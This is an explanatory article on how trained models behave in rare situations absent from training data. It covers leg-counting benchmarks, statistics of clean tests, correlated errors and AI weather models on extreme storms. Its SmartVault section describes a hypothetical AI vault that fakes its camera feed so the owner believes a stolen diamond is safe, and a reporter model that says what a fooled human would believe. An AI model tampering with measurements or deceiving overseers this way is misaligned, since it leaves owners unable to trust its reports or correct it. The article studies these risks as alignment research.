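# How Trained Models Behave in Situations Too Improbable to Appear in Their Training Data

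## The tampering scenario and what training data leave open

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a word or a number. To set the parameters, developers collect examples, let the model produce an output for each, measure the error, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. After enough repetitions of this procedure, known as gradient descent, the model does well on the examples. Generalisation is the question of how the model behaves on other inputs, and it is hardest to answer for situations so improbable that the examples contain none of them.

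### What the examples settle

Training lowers an average. For *n* examples, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and right answers y₁ to yₙ, it looks for a function *f* that makes this quantity small:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ, the loss, measures how far an output is from the right answer. A situation that makes up one example in a million has a millionth of the weight, so getting it wrong every time barely raises the average loss. A situation that never occurs in the training data has no term in the sum. Two functions that agree on all *n* examples therefore have the same average loss, however much they differ on other inputs.

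Suppose someone trains a model to output the number of legs on the animal in a photograph, and every training photograph shows an ordinary animal. One function that fits these examples counts the legs. Another identifies the kind of animal and gives the usual number, four for a dog and two for a bird. More photographs of ordinary animals would not distinguish the two functions, but a photograph of a dog that has lost a leg would, because the first function would output three and the second four.

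The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training examples come from, along with how often each occurs. In the example, it consists of ordinary animals in the proportions in which people photograph them. *Inductive bias* is a learning method's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well, and here it determines whether the model learns to count or to recall. A *distribution shift* is a change between training and use in how often situations occur, as when a veterinary clinic uses the model on injured dogs.

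Inductive bias steers training away from many absurd functions that fit the data, usually without anyone noticing. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mention a function that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, when its answer is "banana". Data collected before 2022 cannot rule it out. They set such cases aside because they expect ordinary regularisation, which penalises or limits needless complexity, to remove them. Regularisation may not remove the rule of recalling the usual number of legs, because that rule is not absurd and may well be simpler than counting.

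Current models sometimes report the number a picture shows and sometimes the usual number. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and an altered version that differs only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. They tested 16 models that take images and text. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave exactly the usual number, which is hard to explain as plain miscounting. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict accuracy on altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but 47.5% on the altered ones.

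An earlier test, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), added one leg to each of 91 birds and mammals. Alzahrani and colleagues also removed parts, and the models gave the usual number most often on those images, about two thirds of the time. Warning the models that some images were altered raised average accuracy on the altered pictures by only 4.3 points. The main test was run with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four models gained only 3.8 points. The experiment shows that a test on ordinary cases can miss a large difference in behaviour, though it does not establish how many three-legged dogs were in the models' training data.

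### The SmartVault

Anyone can check the dog example by looking at the picture and counting, but the case that motivates much of the work on this subject allows no such check. It comes from a report that Christiano and colleagues wrote for the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The report centres on an imagined security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and has a vast array of sensors and of devices that act on the room. The owner can watch through a camera but cannot work the devices well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

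The AI has a learned component, the *predictor*, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. A search procedure tries many sequences, or all of them in the simplest version. Most are far too complicated for the owner to follow, but the owner can look at the predicted images and judge whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Another model learns to reproduce these judgments, so that the search can score many more candidates than a person could look at. The vault then carries out a sequence that scores well.

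Now a thief is coming for the diamond. One sequence of actions keeps the thief out. Another lets the thief take the diamond but makes the camera keep showing it. Both sequences produce the same predicted images and so get the same score, which means the search does not favor the first. In a variant from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video. No part has malfunctioned in either case, since the predictor forecast the images correctly, the owner described them correctly, and the search returned a sequence with a high score. An outcome like this, in which the measurements show a good result that did not happen, is called *measurement tampering*.

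An obvious response is to install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because it may fail against a system that makes sufficiently complex plans and because the owner would have to keep trying to outdo their own vault system. To forecast what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must in some form compute the effects of the tampering, so its internal state should contain the missing fact. They propose training a second model, the *reporter*, to answer questions from that state. However, a reporter can answer every training question correctly and still describe only what a person watching the screen would believe.

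### Why the data lack the case and a search may find it

The predictor can learn from any recording, because the recording contains the right answer. The question "is the diamond still there?" needs a label from somebody who knows. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine collecting the labelled examples while the vault is run by a weak AI whose actions people can fully understand. This AI may sometimes tamper with a camera, but only in extremely obvious ways. Recordings of more skilful tampering would not help much even if some were included, because the people labelling them would be fooled into marking the diamond as safe.

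Convincing tampering is also rare. To fake an image of a diamond, it has to produce a particular pattern of millions of pixels that stays constant over time and agrees between cameras. Most ways of breaking a camera produce a black screen or noise. As Christiano and colleagues observe, a replaced image could look like almost anything, and it looks normal only if someone has worked to make it so. Random actions will hardly ever produce a normal-looking image. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* names the lack of sophisticated tampering attempts to train on as a key difficulty.

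The rarity of tampering among random actions gives little protection when a search chooses the actions. Figures in an appendix to the SmartVault report illustrate this, though they were meant for another argument. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond then looks safe in 2% of cases, and in half of those it is gone. Christiano and colleagues concede that 1% is far too high for random actions, but if both figures were one in a billion, the proportion would still be half.

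They then suppose that some innocent-looking feature of the actions, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, happens to corrupt nearby memory and so prepares an attack on the camera. Among sequences with this feature, the chance of tampering is 49%, and the chance of actually stopping the thief is still 1%. The picture therefore looks good 50% of the time, compared with 2% in general. A search that ranks sequences by their chance of a good picture will favor those with this feature, and 49 out of 50 of the good pictures it finds among them will be false.

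The same effect appears in arithmetic. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test, which checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a smaller number *a* and seeing whether aⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes pass for every *a*, but so do a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers. Between 2 and 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and 7 Carmichael numbers, so more than 99% of the numbers that always pass are prime. But if someone searches that range for a number that always passes, is larger than 17 and is divisible by 17, the only candidates are the Carmichael numbers 561, 1,105 and 2,465, because the extra condition rules out every prime. A demanding goal can do the same to the vault's options if few action sequences protect the diamond from a very good thief and more of them fake the picture.

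Whether a search ends in tampering depends on whether faking the picture is easier than guarding the diamond, which an owner can influence. The Alignment Research Center thinks it is much easier to build sensors that random actions cannot defeat than sensors that withstand a powerful planner trying to defeat them. It also warns that if developers keep improving the sensors, the system may work well for a long time and then fail abruptly. A long record of good results would then be weak evidence of how the system will behave once tampering becomes the easier option.

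### Three things "improbable" can mean

In this discussion, "improbable" covers several kinds of situations that call for different remedies, and it helps to separate three of them. These categories are not an established classification, and a single event can fit more than one.

An input may be rare in use, like the three-legged dog or an attack by an exceptionally good thief. A *tail event* is an event so rare under a given distribution that ordinary sampling is unlikely to show it. Convincing tampering can therefore be a tail event while the weak AI chooses the actions and quite common once a strong search does. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model may still handle an outlier normally, and may handle an innocuous input abnormally.

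A different kind of improbability arises when a question rests on a premise to which the model assigns a very low probability. For example, a predictor might be trained to forecast any sensor's reading from its description, using only descriptions of sensors that someone really installed. The owner then asks what a seismograph under the pedestal would show, although there isn't one and the predictor has enough information to infer that. The intended answer is what such a seismograph would have recorded. But the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that the predictor may instead treat the description as a sign that "something funny is going on" with the dataset, and forecast the readings that such a dataset would contain.

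The SmartVault raises the same problem. Suppose the vault tampers with the camera using physics that no human understands, and the reporter has learned to answer as a human operator of the vault would. One explanation is that the operator stumbled on those actions by chance, in which case they would be as surprised as anyone else and would say that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues admit that something worse is likelier, and suggest, for instance, that the operator is dead and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions. They still consider the first explanation a plausible way for a model to generalise, because models "will never have seen this kind of extreme improbability". Given that the actions occurred, the reporter's answer depends on the relative probabilities of several explanations, all of them minute, and ordinary examples do almost nothing to determine those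 relative probabilities.

Finally, ordinary inputs may lead to a rare output. The Alignment Research Center describes an AI engineering assistant that receives project descriptions and suggests actions, nearly all of them harmless. Its developers want to know how often it would suggest something catastrophic, but if the rate is low enough, even billions of samples may not contain one such suggestion. These rare suggestions matter even without distribution shift, because a model usually spends far longer in use than in training. If one suggestion in a hundred million is catastrophic, a million test runs will most likely include none, but a billion uses will produce about ten. More examples of unusual projects would not necessarily help, since the assistant may suggest something catastrophic for an ordinary project.

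All three kinds of improbability can arise in the vault. The thief's attack may be a rare input, a reporter that answers like a human may assign almost no probability to the trick that defeats the camera, and on an ordinary evening the search may very rarely settle on tampering. In each case, the owner has a large set of examples on which the system does well, but the set does not include the case that decides whether the diamond survives. The owner needs a way to predict how the vault will act in that case, a way to change how it will act, or a way to detect the false picture when it appears on the screen.

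## Calculating how weakly data constrain a rare event

Before choosing a remedy, an assessor can work out how much evidence the vault's good record provides about the rare case. The calculations need little more than multiplication and logarithms, but each depends on assumptions that may be false in the tampering scenario.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose someone runs a model on *n* test inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor can then look for the failure rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

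(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After *n* independent tests without a failure, 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for *n* above 30 and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

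If a model passes a million tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in a million. A model that fails once in ten million uses is well below that limit, and its chance of passing all million tests is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Over a billion uses, it would fail about 100 times. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the assessor would need 30 million tests without a failure. Some methods estimate rates too low to observe, but they use more information than a count of passes and failures.

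The clean result is also weak evidence that the model has no flaw. A flawless model always passes all million tests, and the flawed one passes them all 90% of the time, so someone who first put the chance of the flaw at 50% should lower it only to about 47%.

Real tests usually have far fewer than a million queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the consequences for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that responds harmfully to one request in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through the set without a harmful response, so a clean result is good evidence against common failures. The chance of a clean result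 rises to 59% if the model responds harmfully to one request in 1,000, and to 95% if it does so for one in 10,000.

Aviation has a stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

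Test prompts are often not independent, because many come from the same template. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts, *n*, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

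The rule also assumes that the tester recognises failures. If the owner judges each test from the screen, a vault that fakes the picture passes. A million clean tests would put an upper bound on the rate of visible thefts, but not on the rate of convincing fakes.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit and may be a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate in later calculations can backfire. They prefer to start with an explicit prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and update it on the result. The choice of prior matters a great deal for rare events. After a million tests without a failure, treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand gives an average estimate of about one in a million, while the Jeffreys prior, another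 common "neutral" choice, gives half that.

### How much probability belongs to things never seen

The rule of three applies to a failure that the assessor has already defined. The assessor may also want to know how often the vault will meet a kind of situation that nobody has recorded. The total probability of all the kinds absent from a sample is the *missing mass*, and the *Good-Turing estimate* of it is

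(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

Suppose the owner has a log of 10,000 nights and sorts them into kinds, such as quiet nights, nights with a power cut and nights with a bird in the ventilation shaft. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that a new night will be of a kind absent from the log is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. That is about three nights every two years.

This works because a night whose kind appears only once in the log is new compared with the other 9,999. The share of such nights is therefore a good guide to the chance that the next night will be new. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) recounts that comparing each night with 9,999 others, rather than 10,000, introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

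Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), geneticists now use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes they must sequence to find a given share of genetic variation.

The estimate assumes that the next night comes from the same distribution as the log, and it depends on how the owner sorts the nights. If a power cut in the rain counts as a different kind from a power cut in dry weather, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If the owner sorts by every detail, no two nights are the same, so every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. A useful classification has to group situations that the model handles alike, but the assessor often does not know which those are. The log can also be wrong, because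 the owner would have recorded skilful tampering as a quiet night.

Even with a sensible classification, the guarantees are loose. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that the probability of the missing mass exceeding its average over repeated samples by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of observations. If n is a million and the bound is set at 5%, ε is about 0.0017, or 1,700 in a million. A guarantee that loose cannot rule out an unseen kind of event with a probability of one in a million. The estimate also doesn't indicate whether the model will behave well when something new happens.

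### How little training corrects a misjudged rare event

Tests and logs describe a finished model. A similar calculation shows how strongly training pushes a model to get a rare event right in the first place. Developers usually train a model that outputs probabilities on the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The unit is the *nat*. If an event has true probability *p* and the model gives it probability *q*, the average loss is

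−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = p. Subtracting that lowest value leaves the penalty for getting the probability wrong:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the event has a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) and the model gives it one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), which is too low by a factor of a thousand. The first term is 10⁻⁹ × ln 1,000, or about 6.9 × 10⁻⁹. When x is small, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so the second term is about q − p, or −1.0 × 10⁻⁹. The total is 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ nats per example.

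For comparison, a model that puts the chance of heads on a fair coin at 50.005% incurs a penalty of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats. An error in the fifth decimal place of a common event's probability therefore carries about the same penalty as a thousandfold error in the rare event's probability.

These are averages over the true distribution, and a real dataset may provide even less correction. A billion independent examples have a 37% chance of not including the event at all, in which case the lower figure fits the data better. If the event appears once, the loss on that example is 27.6 nats instead of 20.7, a difference of 6.9 nats spread over a billion examples.

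If the event's true probability is one in a billion and the model gives it one in a million, the penalty is about 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats, roughly 170 times the penalty for an estimate that is a thousand times too low. Training therefore corrects overestimates of the event's probability much more strongly than underestimates.

The model's predictions about what follows the event get the same tiny weight in the average loss. If they are one nat worse than they could be, the average loss rises by only 10⁻⁹. Ordinary examples therefore do little to determine how a reporter would explain a camera trick that it considers nearly impossible.

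A model can get a rare event right even when the penalty for getting it wrong is small. The chance of thirty heads in a row is about 0.93 × 10⁻⁹, and a model that has learned that tosses of a fair coin are independent will give the right figure without having seen such a run. Here the rare event is a combination of common ones, and the model's inductive bias happens to be right. When the bias is wrong, the average loss does almost nothing to correct it unless developers deliberately add rare cases to the training data, for instance through adversarial training, which searches for inputs the model fails on and trains it on them.

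### When use or a search makes the event common

A type of failure that hardly affects the average in training can account for most failures in use. Let Q(x) be how often situation *x* occurs in testing, P(x) how often it occurs in use, and e(x) how often the model fails in it. The failure rate in use is the sum of P(x)e(x) over all situations. If P(x) is at most *k* times Q(x) for every situation, this sum is at most *k* times the failure rate in testing.

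Suppose the model that counts animals' legs gets every three-legged dog wrong and everything else right. If three-legged dogs make up one in 10,000 test photographs and one in 20 at a veterinary clinic, the factor *k* is 500, and the error rate rises from 0.01% to 5%. This is the largest increase possible for that factor. If the model's mistakes had instead been on blurred photographs, which are no more common at the clinic than in the test set, the shift would not have raised the error rate.

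If a situation never occurs in testing, no value of *k* covers it, so there is no bound. Kaur makes the same point about safety tests, where a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption linking the test inputs to the inputs in use. That assumption is not safe to make by default. In Kaur's measurements, prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble deliberate attacks.

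A search also changes the distribution. If one action sequence in a million contains a flaw that produces a convincing false picture, a search that tries a million independently chosen sequences has a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63% chance of trying at least one flawed sequence. With five million sequences, the chance is over 99%. The vault will certainly carry out a flawed sequence it has found if that sequence has the best score, but it may not if many honest sequences score equally well.

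Picking one out of *N* random sequences can make a flaw at most *N* times as common as it is among random sequences. By the rule of three, a million clean tests on random sequences give a limit of 3 in a million. Multiplying that by a million candidates gives 3, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. To keep the risk below 1% per search, the flaw must occur in fewer than one random sequence in 100 million. Showing this would take 300 million clean tests, and someone would have to be able to spot a fake in every one. The calculation also does not cover a planner that builds or improves its sequence step by step, because such a planner can reach sequences that random choice would almost never produce.

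### When several models agree

Another option is to train three models to classify the diamond as safe or gone, and to trust them only when they agree. Suppose each wrongly classifies the diamond as safe in 1% of the cases where it is gone. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, of these cases. If they err on the same cases, all three are wrong in one in 100. The individual error rates do not show which of these is closer to the truth.

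For two models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of shared error as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 1% and a correlation of 0.3, both models are wrong 0.31% of the time, about 31 times as often as under independence. With three or more models, even knowing the correlation of every pair is not enough to calculate how often all of them fail together, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains.

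Models trained on the same data may fail together because they lack the same cases. Suppose three models share training data that lacks a kind of input making up 2% of those they meet in use. On these inputs each model is wrong half the time, independently of the others, and on all other inputs it is always right. Each model then has an error rate of 1%, but all three are wrong on 2% × 1/8 of inputs, or 2,500 in a million. If use changes so that every input is of the missing kind, all three are wrong one time in eight. Similar inductive biases make joint failure more likely, because the models may then guess the same way on the missing inputs.

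People who work separately also make the same mistakes. The classic experiment is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in which 27 students at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without discussing it. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. For example, four of the students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

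In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents from several companies. They found 429 inputs on which programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

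Models that judge text also tend to make errors on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Choosing models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read truth judgments from the internal activations of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

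Measuring the shared failures directly would also take more testing than is practical. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

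Training one model on cameras, another on laser range-finders and a third on microphones removes some shared causes of error, since a fogged lens doesn't affect a microphone, but it may not make the models' errors independent. If the same people label all the recordings by looking at the screen, their mistakes enter all three datasets. One act, such as swapping the diamond for a good replica, may also mislead all three sensors, because they observe the same room under the same laws of physics. The models could disagree often, for instance by raising false alarms on different nights, and still miss the same 1% of thefts.

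Different sensors are worth having, but the assessor still needs a reason to believe that they fail independently in the case that matters. Even if they do, a large enough search can find an action sequence that defeats them all. If a random sequence has a 1% chance of defeating each of three sensors, independently of the others, one sequence in a million defeats all three. A search over a million random sequences has a 63% chance of trying at least one of these.

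## Testing models beyond the extremes in their training data

Researchers can calculate how loosely the data constrain a model in a rare case. They can also test what the model does there by withholding severe cases from training. They choose a measure of severity, such as the air pressure at the centre of a storm, remove every training case beyond some threshold, train the model on the rest, and test it on cases beyond the threshold. Some severe cases are hard for any model, so they also need a version trained on the full training set for comparison. A third version, trained with an equal amount of mild data removed instead, shows whether the first model did poorly only because it had less data.

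In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), a network trained on sin(x) for x between −π and π failed outside that range. The training data could not have ruled this out, since one polynomial stays within 0.007 of the sine wave throughout the range but gives about 11.9 at x = 2π, where the sine is 0. Describing each point by its sine and cosine removes the problem, because points beyond the range then fall on a circle that the training points already cover. Whether an input lies outside the training data therefore depends on how the input is described.

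### Hurricane forecasts without strong hurricanes

Weather forecasting suits this kind of experiment because the strongest storms are rare but well documented. An AI weather model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later, and repeating this step produces a forecast for several days. Most of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Meteorologists call an event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

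Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they cut every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and the cut removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. For a control set, they removed as many samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained the model five times on each set, from different random starting parameters, and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. With 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, this made 5,100 forecasts for each training set.

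One test storm was Hurricane Lee of 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. The versions trained with strong storms forecast the intensification about a day late, but in almost all of their forecasts the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. In every forecast by the version trained without them, Lee weakened at first, then slowly regained strength, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

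The other storms showed the same pattern. If a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. An emergency planner would have seen a plausible forecast of a moderate storm, with no sign that it was wrong.

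Standard scores did not reveal the problem. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strongest cyclones. The control version did well on Category 5 storms, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the failure.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin, and forecast pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many of them. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, the version trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the one trained on everything. The researchers found this surprising because the inputs implicitly contain the location. They suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer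 strong storms to learn from.

Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although many in the reduced training set had equally low pressure. Heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, while mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Strong storms with the same mechanism did help, even when they were in another ocean.

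The version trained on everything seems to have done better because it had seen strong storms, not because it had learned the physics of cyclones. Like the version that failed, it violated a basic balance between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, and by that measure it was no more physically consistent. The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather, partly because each of the 25 training runs took about a week on four graphics processors.

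### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The highest figure for the area in the training data of three newer weather models was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres, while the third model, FuXi, forecast less than 33. One day ahead, FuXi forecast 44 millimetres.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) consider two explanations. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have used what they learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the researchers call *translocation*. The training data did contain many storms of the same type, with at least as much rain, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

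To test this, the team trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

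This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on distant storms. It is weaker evidence about what GraphCast would do if those storms had never happened, because the altered data still included them, with their rainfall capped. The model could learn a ceiling of 30 millimetres from these false measurements. Deleting the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have removed the examples of heavier rain without adding false evidence of a limit.

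Similar cases in the training data were also not always enough. Sun and colleagues picked five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each brought about 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included a storm of the same type with 126 millimetres, yet its five-day forecasts for these storms peaked at between 30 and 60 millimetres. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and a forecast that puts a narrow band of rain in the wrong place is penalised twice, for the rain it missed and for the rain that never fell. More examples of heavy rain might not reduce this smoothing.

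### Records, averages and fair comparisons

The largest test of AI models on record-breaking weather at first seemed to show a general failure. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a high-resolution physical simulation run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It used cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979. These included 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each place and time separately. The AI models were mostly better on ordinary weather, but HRES was better on records at almost every forecast range. The further a temperature exceeded the old heat record, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural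 problem with extrapolation.

Two papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The AI models in the test give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so their forecasts tend towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees and the record is 41. The best forecast by that measure is 40. If an evaluator later looks only at days that reached 42, this forecast is always two degrees too low and misses the record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that the apparent error grows as the evaluator selects more extreme days. HRES, by contrast, simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast the extreme.

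Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. HRES also did better when they selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record. But they were still comparing an average with a single scenario.

A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physical ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered the physical ensemble's share to 9% to 16%, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's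 Brier score for records (the average squared error of the forecast probabilities) was 24% lower than the uncorrected physical ensemble's, while the statistical correction lowered the score by 14%.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also on 2022. All four beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold records at every range from two to ten days. Three also did so for wind, though two of these lost their advantage at longer ranges when the threshold was well above the old record. For heat, the advantage grew as the threshold moved further beyond the record, but the most extreme threshold left only 28 observations, some of them possibly from the same heatwave. Much of the gain at that threshold came from fewer false alarms, since the physical ensemble's forecast probability of such heat was about eight times the actual frequency. On those 28 observations alone, WeatherNext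 2 was 18% worse than the physical ensemble, although this comparison again has the selection problem because it includes only cases that happened.

The choice of reference data also affects which model appears more accurate. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single forecasts for 2020 by comparing them with two sets of reference data. On record-breaking events, the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors when the reference was its own starting data.

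These results are evidence against a general claim that AI models cannot forecast record-breaking events, but they do not show that the models extrapolate beyond their training data. A heatwave that breaks the record in one place may resemble ordinary summer weather in another, and none of these comparisons removed similar cases elsewhere from the training data.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than the physical ensemble did, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a cyclone database as well as the usual weather data. It forecasts intensity better than specialised physical models do. This fits the idea that earlier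 models lacked suitable examples, though WeatherNext Cyclones may differ from them in other ways too.

Storms can also be unusual in ways other than strength. Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physical models overall, but did poorly on typhoons that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025). An experiment that withheld only the most intense storms would not have tested for this weakness.

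### Rare sentences

It is hard to check the probabilities a language model assigns because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by making an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. Because GPT-2 gives an exact probability to every sequence of words, the true probabilities were known. They then trained new models on a million generated sequences and tested them on 500,000 others.

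The new models gave most of the test sequences too little probability, and the shortfall was greater for rarer ones. One of the models learned almost exactly the right probabilities for sequences in the training set, both common and rare. Training on 30 million sequences reduced the error on new sequences, but the improvement levelled off.

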